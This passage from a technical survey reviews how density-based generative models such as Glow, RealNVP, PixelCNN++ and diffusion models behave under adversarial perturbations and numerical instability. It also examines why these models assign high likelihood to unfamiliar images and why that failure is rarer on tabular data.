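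A defence could improve on the hybrid model's 5.9 bits per dimension by at most about 1.8. Each value in a photograph has 17 brightness levels within a distance of 8 (fewer if it is near black or white), so the photograph has about 17^3,072 neighbours. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so under any model the least probable neighbour scores at least log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits per dimension.

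A score of 5.9 is still bad for an anomaly detector. It is 2.3 bits per dimension worse than the score of a clean image, which makes the attacked image about 2^7,000 times less probable. Hybrid training prevents the total collapse, but an attacker could probably still get an ordinary photograph flagged as anomalous.

Pope and colleagues did not try stronger attacks on the hybrid model, or attacks designed around its training. Such tests matter because a defence can look good simply by making the attacker's gradients useless. Uesato and colleagues call this obscurity, and check for it with an attack that estimates the gradient from finite steps in random directions. When they tested an adversarially trained classifier, only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not this one. That is encouraging for adversarial training in general, but a density is a different target from a class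 label, and someone would need to repeat the check on a flow.

Pope and colleagues also did not measure OOD detection after hybrid training. It could well get worse, because the training raises the density of perturbed photographs. This must lower the density elsewhere, and it may also raise the density of other images with similar fine patterns. It is also unknown whether the hybrid model resists the attack that makes noise look likely.

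Li and Kluger's method is similar to this defence but milder. They train an autoregressive network (PixelCNN++ with added attention layers) on images with many levels of random noise, and give it the noise level as an input. In the version with the strongest effect, the score on clean images worsens from 2.91 to 3.20, while the score when half the pixel values are changed by one intensity level improves from 3.83 to 3.62. They tested the method only against random noise.

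### When a computed density stops being valid

The change-of-variables formula assumes that the network is invertible. Glow is invertible in exact arithmetic, but computers round intermediate results. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) shows that rounding errors can grow large enough to make such networks non-invertible in practice.

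Their simplest example is a coupling block that multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each block makes the difference between two inputs ten times smaller. After about eight blocks, inputs that started 1 apart differ by 10⁻⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve at this size. Going backwards, each block multiplies the rounding errors by ten. If the forward pass makes a rounding error δ₁ and the inverse pass adds δ₂, then

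reconstruction error ≤ Lip(F⁻¹) · ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖

where Lip(F⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues speak of an exploding inverse when the stretching factors of the inverse can become arbitrarily large.

Affine coupling layers provably have no global limit on how much they can stretch distances, in either the forward or the inverse direction. This is because the derivative of x_b · exp(s(x_a)) with respect to x_a contains x_b itself, so it grows without limit as x_b does. An additive layer, which only shifts x_b by t(x_a), stretches distances by at most 1 + Lip(t) in both directions.

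Maximum likelihood training discourages an exploding inverse only at the training images, where the log-determinant penalises the network for squeezing inputs together.

To see what happens elsewhere, Behrmann and colleagues took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, mapped images to z and back, and checked whether the original returned. They used 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. The reconstruction overflowed to infinity for:

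- 100% of images of random noise, for each of three kinds of noise
- 39% of Tiny ImageNet photographs
- 37% of texture photographs
- 25% of photographs of places
- none of the SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-10 images

They conclude that likelihoods on such inputs are not meaningful, because the formula no longer applies. This goes a little too far, since computing a density only requires the forward pass, and a failed inverse does not prove that the forward pass was inaccurate. The rounded network is, however, no longer guaranteed to be one-to-one. If two different inputs map to the same z, the model counts the probability around z twice, and the densities it returns may not integrate to 1.

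This failure is sometimes obvious. On a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, a large affine model returned "not a number" as the density at points outside the training region. More often, the computer returns an ordinary-looking number. The failure does not explain the high densities that flows give to SVHN, however, because Glow inverted every SVHN image accurately.

An attacker can also cause the failure on familiar data. Behrmann and colleagues trained flows on photographs of faces stored with 32 brightness levels per value, then searched within the dequantisation noise of a training image for the point with the worst reconstruction. Any point in this range is a valid training input and differs from the centre of its cell by at most half a level, or 4 levels on the usual scale of 256. With 200 gradient steps, they found points that looked identical to the original but whose reconstruction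 failed completely. Restricting the scale factors to between 0.5 and 1 did not prevent this.

Residual Flows were much more robust. Each of their layers computes x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which limits how much the layer and its inverse can stretch distances. None of the reconstructions overflowed on any of the datasets above, and the search within the dequantisation noise found only errors that disappeared when the iterative inverse ran for longer. The reconstruction error stayed small everywhere, although on CIFAR-10 images it averaged 0.03, compared with 0.00006 for Glow.

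A flow can be stable without losing much likelihood. In a comparison of Glow-like models on CIFAR-10 test images, additive coupling scored 3.55 bits per dimension, affine coupling 3.51, and affine coupling with restricted scales 3.50. Only the ordinary affine model had visible reconstruction errors on its own samples.

A Residual Flow's density may be vulnerable to attack even though its inverse is stable. A stable inverse limits how much the network can shrink distances, but the attack of Pope and colleagues exploits directions in which the network expands them. Each layer of the Residual Flow trained on faces can expand a distance by a factor of up to 1.98, so the upper bound for all 48 layers is more than 10¹⁴. The true factor is surely far smaller, but the theory does not show that. Behrmann and colleagues attacked the reconstruction, not the log-likelihood.

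### Raising the density of a diffusion model

The probability flow equation also gives diffusion models a density. In *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) tried to raise this density in a published diffusion model for CIFAR-10, to test whether an attacker can find an image that is both complex and likely. They measured an image's complexity as the size of its PNG file in bytes, divided by the number of values in the image.

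They tried six attacks. Two start from a test photograph and may change each pixel value by up to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under 8 brightness levels. One of these also rewards fine patterns, to keep the image complex. Two others start from random noise with a limit of 0.16, about 20 brightness levels, and one of them raises only the Gaussian term, log p(z). The "reverse integration" attack changes each value of z by up to 0.16 and runs the equation backwards to get an image. In the last attack, the only limit is the range of pixel values.

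The table gives one example of each. The log-density is per dimension and higher means more probable, unlike bits per dimension.

| Image | Log-density per dimension | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.33 | 0.80 |
| Near the photograph | 3.49 | 0.78 |
| Near the photograph, rewarding fine patterns | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| Reverse integration | 6.69 | 0.40 |
| Near random noise | 1.27 | 0.83 |
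| Near random noise, Gaussian term only | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Unrestricted | 3.72 | 0.60 |

Arvinte and colleagues ran their attacks on 20 samples, and none produced an image with both high density and high complexity. The attacks that raised the density did so by making the image smoother. When the researchers rewarded fine patterns, the density did not rise for most samples. They conclude that the density is robust against attacks of this kind.

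This is robustness in an unusual sense, because the second row of the table is a successful attack by the standards of the previous sections. A change of under 8 brightness levels raised the log-density by 1.16 nats (1.7 bits) per dimension, more than twice the 0.72 bits that a Gaussian could gain on average. This change would make it easier to fool a detector that flags low densities. The results show that the attacker has to remove detail to gain the extra density.

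The negative result is also weaker than it looks, because the attacks had trouble converging. The one that started near random noise was the most unstable and sometimes diverged, which Arvinte and colleagues call a sign of gradient masking. In one run, optimising only the Gaussian term gave a higher final density than optimising the whole log-likelihood, so the full attack had not found the maximum. The time and memory required probably made the attacks hard to improve, since one gradient step took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory, and the full 500 steps would take nearly five hours.

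The numbers also depend on the equation solver. The attacks used a fast solver with 21 steps, and Arvinte and colleagues then measured the results with a more accurate one that took 1,001 steps. For the unrestricted example, the fast solver gave 4.88 and the accurate one 3.72. For reverse integration, the fast solver's value was too low rather than too high, at 4.67 compared with 6.69. These gaps are at least as large as the gain from the attack near the photograph.

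Some of the densities are suspiciously high. One brightness level is 2/255 wide on the scale from −1 to 1. If the log-density were above 4.85 per dimension throughout the cell corresponding to a stored image, the cell would have a probability greater than 1. The reverse integration example is well above this threshold, as are most of the single-colour images tested, which reached 7.55. Either the model has spikes narrower than one brightness level at these images, or the solver is inaccurate.

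Arvinte and colleagues call their model robust, while Pope and colleagues call their models extremely sensitive. The results are compatible because Arvinte and colleagues did not try to lower the density of a photograph. Nobody seems to have checked whether a small perturbation can make the probability flow density collapse as Glow's does.

### Autoregressive models and newer flows

Autoregressive models have received even less attention. *PixelDefend* (2017) perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 brightness levels to fool a classifier, and the images' log-likelihood under a separately trained PixelCNN fell systematically. Because these attacks targeted the classifier, they show only that the density falls as a side effect.

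Uesato and colleagues come closest to a direct attack. They added the PixelCNN's log-likelihood to the attacker's objective, so that each gradient step pushed the classifier towards an error and raised the density. With the same limit of 8 levels, the resulting images fooled the classifier and had a higher likelihood than the original clean photographs. An autoregressive density is therefore easy to raise, even when the attacker must also fool a classifier.

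In the original *PixelDefend* experiments, gradient steps meant to raise the likelihood lowered it instead. Uesato and colleagues got these steps to work by using the smooth mixture of logistic curves from PixelCNN++ in place of a table of 256 probabilities. The earlier failure came from a weakness in the attack and was not evidence that the density was robust.

Nobody seems to have published an attack that searches for the small perturbation that lowers an autoregressive model's density the most. The drop in log-density would probably be less extreme than Glow's. A logistic distribution's log-density falls in proportion to the distance from its centre, while a Gaussian's falls with the square of the distance, so a badly mispredicted pixel lowers the log-density less. However, changing one pixel also changes the predictions for many later pixels, which an attacker could exploit.

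A limited search of the literature from 2024 to 2026 also found no direct attack on the log-likelihood of a flow, including TarFlow and its successors. The nearest work uses flows for other purposes. *FlowPure* (2025), for example, uses a continuous flow to clean perturbed images before classification, so the attacks in that paper target the classifier's prediction.

People still build security tools on these densities. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects intrusion detection systems in the energy sector against attackers who try to copy them by sending large numbers of synthetic queries. It computes the likelihood of each query with a continuous flow and flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range for legitimate ones. Attackers might get past this threshold if they could raise the likelihood of their synthetic queries, as Pope and colleagues did with noise images.

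## Unfamiliar inputs that receive high density

A density threshold can fail even without an attacker, because some unfamiliar images get a higher density than images like those in the training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained small versions of Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and then scored other kinds of images. The table gives the average bits per dimension; lower values mean higher density.

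| Training set | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images | Single-colour image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) | 0.34 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) | 0.59 | 15.8 |

Under a Glow model trained only on CIFAR-10, a typical SVHN house number is about 2^3,300 times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted, so outliers don't explain the gap. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.06 bits per dimension on house numbers, only 0.33 better than the one trained on CIFAR-10.

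Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering with RealNVP, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. It also appeared when they trained Glow on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and tested it on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave a much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet itself, and a slightly higher one to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes).

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigns higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, but a Glow trained on SVHN does not favour CIFAR-10 images in the same way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 5.5% for the first model and 99.1% for the second. Testing only the second model would make the detector look excellent.

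Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, which left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN received higher likelihoods throughout training.

### The volume term

In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, the house numbers had a slightly lower Gaussian term, log p(z), than the photographs, as one would hope, but a much higher log-determinant. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu and colleagues) reports that Glow's log-likelihood and log-determinant rank CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9975. The log-likelihood's correlation with the Gaussian term is only 0.59.

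If the flow maps its training data to a standard Gaussian, the Gaussian term of the log-density can't vary much. With 3,072 dimensions, the term's standard deviation is √(3,072/2), or about 39 nats, which is less than 0.02 bits per dimension. The gap in log-density between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is more than 50 times larger.

Removing the influence of the log-determinant doesn't solve the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values, so its log-determinant is the same for every input. This model also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, with the difference now coming from the Gaussian term.

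### The argument from means and variances

The constant-volume model is simple enough for a rough calculation. Near a point x₀, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-density by its second-order expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives. They take x₀ to be the mean image and assume that both datasets share it. Averaging over a dataset with covariance Σ removes the linear term and turns the quadratic one into ½ tr(HΣ). The average advantage of SVHN is then

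½ tr( H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) )

For the constant-volume Glow with a standard Gaussian, they reduce this to

½ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in red, green and blue, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The α's depend on the network's weights, but their squares can't be negative, so SVHN should score at least as high as CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. The formula also accounts for the asymmetry, because it predicts an advantage for SVHN even when the model was trained on SVHN.

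"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" says that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. This explanation also correctly predicted that moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey, which lowers the variance, would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

However, this account is too simple, because the derivation leaves out the derivatives of the shift networks and so treats the flow as if it only mixed the three colours within each pixel. The resulting expression depends on the variance of each pixel separately, not on how neighbouring pixels vary together.

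In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary Glow, with scaling layers, on two artificial datasets. They made one by drawing every pixel value at random and the other by drawing one random colour per image. Each pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets, and the variance is larger than in CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts equal likelihoods for the two sets, both below CIFAR-10's. But Glow gave the noise a lower likelihood than every CIFAR-10 image and the single-colour images a higher likelihood than nearly all of them.

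Lu and colleagues tested the variance account directly by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN. The average pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the likelihood of the house numbers fell below that of the photographs. (They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change they report fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 brightness levels.)

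Part of this fall was unavoidable, and the rest is due to the model. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 levels has an entropy of about 2.75 bits per value, so the noisy images must average at least about that under any model, compared with 2.39 for clean house numbers in the table above.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order expansion is far too coarse, but their experiment seems to refute only the version that treats each pixel separately. For a Gaussian with covariance K, the Hessian H of the log-density is −K⁻¹, so the full expression penalises variance most in the directions where the Gaussian is narrowest, which in photographs correspond to fine patterns. Single-colour images have no variance in those directions and noise has a great deal, so the full expression would correctly rank single-colour images highest and noise lowest. It would also predict a large fall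 in density when noise is added to images of house numbers.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the high densities by the way a coupling layer uses one half of the values to predict the other. Consider one value in the last layer, and let e be the difference between the value and the shift network's prediction of it. The layer outputs z = e · exp(s), which contributes

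s − ½ e² exp(2s)

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The best choice is exp(s) = 1/|e|, and the contribution is then −log |e| − ½. Every halving of the prediction error therefore gains log 2 nats, or exactly one bit.

A layer can thus assign high likelihood to any image whose hidden half it can predict. RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Glow and the later layers of RealNVP split the channels after rearranging the image, which has the same effect. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours doesn't require information about what the image shows, and is most accurate in large patches of one colour. By the calculation above, the gap of 1.07 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN would arise if the prediction errors on SVHN's house numbers were on average about half as large as those on CIFAR-10.

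Kirichenko and colleagues inspected the outputs of the shift and scale networks to check this. In a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the networks predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothing. The outline of the digit was recognisable in z, which should look like noise.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the top and bottom halves of the image in alternate layers, so that neighbouring pixels were mostly unavailable. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing can't predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then used. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

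The flow still learns features specific to its training set. In another experiment, a RealNVP trained on CelebA computed z for an image of a house number. The part of z corresponding to the centre of the image was replaced with random Gaussian values, and the flow was run backwards. A face appeared in the middle, while the surroundings stayed the same. The flow had learned about faces, but this made little difference to the log-likelihood of a house number.

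### Changing the masks and the inputs

If local prediction is the cause, making it harder should lower the density of unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues compared RealNVP models of the same size with three kinds of mask:

- With the checkerboard mask, digits scored higher than clothing, and house numbers higher than faces.
- With the half-image mask, the unfamiliar images still scored higher on average, but by less.
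- With a "cycle" mask, which updates one quarter of the image at a time using the previous quarter, clothing scored higher than digits on average. Faces still scored slightly lower than house numbers.

A second change forced information in the shift and scale networks through a narrow layer of 10 to 150 values, so that the networks could no longer copy fine detail. For the flow trained on FashionMNIST, narrowing this layer lowered the scores of the digits but hardly changed those of the clothing. For the flow trained on CelebA, the ranking also improved, but SVHN images still scored slightly higher than CelebA images. These results support the explanation, but neither change reliably detects unfamiliar colour images.

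Maximum likelihood training does not prevent a model from assigning high density to unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, another density exists that gives the same values to the training images and arbitrarily high values to any finite set of other images. The proof draws a tiny ball around each training image and moves all the probability outside the balls to the other images. This greatly lowers the likelihood of test images, so evaluating the model on held-out images would reveal the problem. That evaluation would not reveal a milder version, for the same reason that it does not reveal Theis and colleagues' mixture with white noise. Moving 1% of the model's probability onto a few images of house numbers would lower the log-likelihood of any other photograph by only about 0.01 nats.

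Flows have the capacity to separate the datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. However, the trained model assigned CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the benefit of training against SVHN did not extend to another unfamiliar dataset.

RealNVP detected unfamiliar images better when it was fitted to features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of to pixels. For a flow trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 6.3% to 99.99%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 6.0% to 73%. EfficientNet produced 1,792 features per image, which is more than half the number of pixel values, so the smaller input is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. However, the detector depends on what EfficientNet learned from labelled photographs,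 and 73% is still poor for two datasets that a person could easily tell apart.

### Compressed size as a predictor of likelihood

Serrà and colleagues looked for a property of an image that predicts its likelihood without any knowledge of the training set, and used its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between PNG size and log-likelihood across 12 datasets was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for PixelCNN++. The correlation was weaker for models trained on FashionMNIST, at −0.77 for both.

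These correlations pool all the datasets, including pure noise and single-colour images. Such extremes inflate correlations, so the AUROCs are more informative. The table compares a detector that flags images with low likelihood under Glow to one that uses no model and flags images with large PNG files. The familiar images are from CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow's likelihood | PNG size alone |
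|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58% | 48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66% | 55% |
| CelebA | 62% | 41% |
| Traffic signs | 61% | 36% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. This is true for the simplest images and for noise. But Glow gives traffic signs a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs more often than not, even though the signs mostly compress better. The same is true of faces. Probably, to some extent, Glow has learned something about CIFAR-10 beyond compressibility and PNG also misses some of the regularities that Glow exploits.

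In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also divided images of random noise into square blocks, from 1 to 32 pixels wide, and replaced each block with its average colour. The likelihood rose steadily with block size, which they attribute to falling complexity. However, averaging also reduces contrast. Each doubling of the block width halves the standard deviation of the colours, and a block of 32 by 32 pixels is close to mid-grey. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of complexity from that of variance, which Nalisnick and colleagues emphasise. The images with one random colour, which have high variance and high likelihood, are better evidence for complexity.

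*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that input complexity also strongly affects the likelihood bound of diffusion models, through the terms for low noise levels, where the network has to predict fine detail.

### The same ranking in very different networks

Lu and colleagues asked whether this pattern depends on the type of model. They tested Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image one element at a time, as a language model predicts words. They also tested DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which turn images into features and do not define a density of their own.

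To compare such different networks, they separate the trained network from the density estimator built on it. For autoregressive models, the estimator is the usual log-likelihood. For networks that output features, the estimator uses the Jacobian to score an image by how much the network expands volume around it. This score corresponds to the log-determinant in a flow, and would be most of a true log-density if the features were roughly Gaussian. For DINOv2 and I-JEPA, it is better understood as a score than as a density.

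Ranking images from most to least probable agreed closely with ranking them from smallest to largest JPEG file. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT. The pattern holds within a single test set, so it is more general than the confusion between photographs and house numbers.

Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the 10% of images to which an original model gave the lowest density, which are the most complex ones. The new models still ranked simple images highest. Two PixelCNN++ models trained this way ranked unseen CIFAR-10 images much as the original model did, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.98 between their rankings and the original's.

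Lu and colleagues then trained the models on a single image, the one with the lowest density. Glow's ranking still correlated with the original at 0.84 to 0.89, and iGPT's ranking also stayed similar. PixelCNN++'s correlation was only 0.13. Its ranking followed superficial similarity to the training image, and the researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the image's colours and textures.

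Comparing untrained and trained networks helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. An untrained Glow ranks images somewhat like the trained one, with a correlation of 0.48. For iGPT and PixelCNN++, the correlation is close to zero, so their ranking must come from training.

Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation fits most of this. Even a cluttered photograph contains thousands of pairs of similar neighbouring pixels, so a network can learn from one image that neighbours resemble each other, which makes any smooth image easy to predict. But this explanation was developed for coupling layers, and it is less clear why it would apply to DINOv2 or I-JEPA. Lu and colleagues say the cause is unresolved.

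DINOv2 did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10, where its ranking correlated only weakly with those of most other models. Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the small images considerably to fit the network, and they suspect that this disturbed the ranking. I-JEPA and the diffusion model also needed enlarged images but still followed the pattern, so the enlargement can't be the whole reason. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model had correlations of 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG complexity. These correlations are clear but much weaker than those for PixelCNN++ on small images.

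Nobody seems to have published a test of TarFlow or its successors on unfamiliar images, but they seem likely to fail in the same way. *STARFlow* (2025) describes such flows as next-token prediction with a shift and a scale, which means that they give predictable images higher density, as other autoregressive models do. iGPT, the closest relative that Lu and colleagues tested, is also a transformer and follows the same pattern. The versions of TarFlow trained with wide Gaussian noise could behave differently, because the noise hides much of the fine detail that separates simple images from complex ones.

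### Text

For language models, the effect of complexity may be reversed, but the evidence is thin. Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, scored 3,204 Wikipedia sentences with ten models, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B. They measured complexity by how deeply each sentence's grammatical structure is nested. They report that words in complex sentences were on average 1.4 to 1.5 times as probable as words in simple ones.

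Sentence length could explain this, because deeply nested sentences tend to be long, and later words are easier to predict when more context precedes them. But the probability of a whole sentence, which is the closer analogue of an image's likelihood, still falls as words are added. The sign of the result is also a problem, because Kalhan and colleagues define their score as a negative log-likelihood, so the positive gap they report would mean that complex sentences are less probable.

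Their experiment with an artificial language avoids some of these difficulties. They trained four small models on sentences with seven different depths of nesting, each equally common, and the models gave slightly too much probability to the deeper levels. It is unclear how far this applies to real text.

### Why the failure is rare in tables of data

Much anomaly detection is done on tables, with one row per patient, payment or machine, rather than on images or text. Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two tabular datasets from particle physics, with 15 and 50 features. They trained it on one class and treated the other as unfamiliar. The AUROCs were between 71% and 88%, and the familiar class scored higher on average every time.

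Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended this to all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard benchmark. They used NICE, an early flow whose coupling layers only shift values, and flagged the rows with the lowest likelihood. The flow's average AUROC was 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best of the 13 competing detectors. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one dataset, yeast (46.5%), and was between 50% and 60% on four others.

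A low AUROC could just mean that the anomalies are hard to find, so Kim and colleagues count a result as a real failure only if most competing detectors do better and the smallest of their leads exceeds a threshold. No dataset met this criterion. The second condition is very lenient, since a single competitor with a tiny lead is enough to keep a result from counting as a failure. On yeast, seven of the 13 competitors did better, but one of them by only 0.02 percentage points. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on using the smallest lead. The largest lead any competitor had on any dataset was 17 points, whereas good detectors beat Glow by more than 80 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

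Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. One is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the features are independent, their log-densities add up, so a small advantage in log-density for the anomalies grows in proportion to the number of features d, while the random spread grows only as √d. If the anomalies have an average advantage of 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the AUROC is about 44% with 20 features, which is close to chance, and 2.5% with 3,072.

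They tested this on images by reducing each one to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a RealNVP. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30. With CelebA as the training set, it rose from 12% to 47%. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, where the detector works well, it fell from 99% to 86%. These changes match the calculation. But no pair in which SVHN was the unfamiliar set got above 50%, so using fewer dimensions reduces the failure without removing it.

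A large number of features doesn't by itself cause the failure either. The widest dataset in the benchmark has 1,555 features, and the flow's AUROC on it was 87%.

The other proposed reason is that the features in a table are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image datasets, and between 39% and 81% for the four tabular datasets they give as examples. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow did not come first or second, 82% had a ratio below one half. That figure means little without the corresponding one for the other 19 datasets, because low ratios may be common among those too.

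The flow also did well on ten sets of features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text, beating the six deep-learning competitors on nine of them. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results for EfficientNet features. Some AUROCs were still low, such as 58% for SVHN features and 50% for film reviews.

These findings may not extend to all tabular data. Genomic datasets can have tens of thousands of features, many of them strongly correlated because the genes take part in the same biological processes. In both respects they are more like images than like the tables in ADBench. Kim and colleagues did not test such data in raw form, noting that biologists usually reduce the number of features before analysis.

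## Whether high density on unfamiliar inputs is the model's mistake

A model fitted to photographs of animals and vehicles can give images of house numbers a high density. This looks like a mistake because house numbers are foreign to those photographs, and researchers have defended three explanations for it. The true distribution of the photographs may itself have a high density at house numbers. Density may be the wrong measure of whether an input is unfamiliar, since it depends on the coordinates that describe the input. Or the model may fit well on average and still be badly wrong in regions the training data don't cover.

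### Entropy can outweigh foreignness

A model that has learned the training distribution exactly can still assign higher density to foreign data than to its training data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example in which the training data follow N(0, 1) and the foreign data follow N(0, ε²), with ε below 1. The foreign data lie closer to the peak, so their average log-density under the model is (1 − ε²)/2 nats higher than that of the training data. With ε = 0.5, using low density to detect foreign data gives an AUROC of about 30%.

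Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive a general version. Let P be the distribution of the familiar data, Q that of the foreign data, and p the model's density. For any input, log p(x) = log P(x) − log (P(x)/p(x)). Averaging over samples from P gives

E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p)

The entropy H(P) is the average of −log P(x), and is high for varied, unpredictable data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖p) is the average of log (P(x)/p(x)). It is zero if the model is perfect and positive otherwise. The same step for the foreign data gives E_Q[log p] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p), and subtracting one from the other gives

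E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A density threshold works on average only if the model p assigns a higher expected log-density to inputs from the training distribution P than to inputs from the unfamiliar distribution Q. The difference between these expectations is KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P). Training can shrink KL(P‖p), but it can't change either entropy. Even with a perfect model, the threshold therefore works on average only if KL(Q‖p), which measures how much Q differs from the model's distribution, exceeds the entropy gap H(P) − H(Q).

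If P is N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, a perfect model p of P gives foreign data from Q = N(0, 0.25 I), which have half the standard deviation, a log-density 1,152 nats higher on average than samples from P. This is because Q's entropy is 1,536 · log 4 = 2,129 nats lower than P's, while KL(Q‖p) is only 977 nats. The difference in log-density is 0.54 bits per dimension, about half the gap between house numbers and photographs under Glow.

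A higher average log-density doesn't guarantee that most foreign samples score higher than familiar ones, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the difference in log-density between a random foreign sample and a random familiar one has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the foreign sample scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here σ² is 1,632, so this happens at least 99.8% of the time, and the AUROC falls from 30% in one dimension to nearly zero in 3,072.

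The published Glow scores allow a rough version of this calculation for images. House numbers score 2.39 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.06 under one trained on house numbers. No model's average score can be below the entropy, so the entropy of the house numbers is at most 2.06, and KL(Q‖p) is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This is a heavy penalty for unfamiliarity, but it would have to be at least 1.40 bits per dimension to give house numbers a lower average log-density than the CIFAR-10 photographs, which score 3.46.

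In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added Gaussian noise to house numbers, as Lu and colleagues did, and found that Glow's AUROC approached 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise at that level has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value, so the noisy house numbers can't score much better than the photographs. The ordering therefore had to reverse at about this noise level. The experiment confirms this calculation but explains little about why clean house numbers score so well.

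### Typicality

In the Gaussian example, distance from the centre easily separates the two datasets. The squared distance is close to 3,072 for a familiar sample, with a standard deviation of 78, and near 768 for a foreign one. The probability that a familiar sample lands that close to the centre is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

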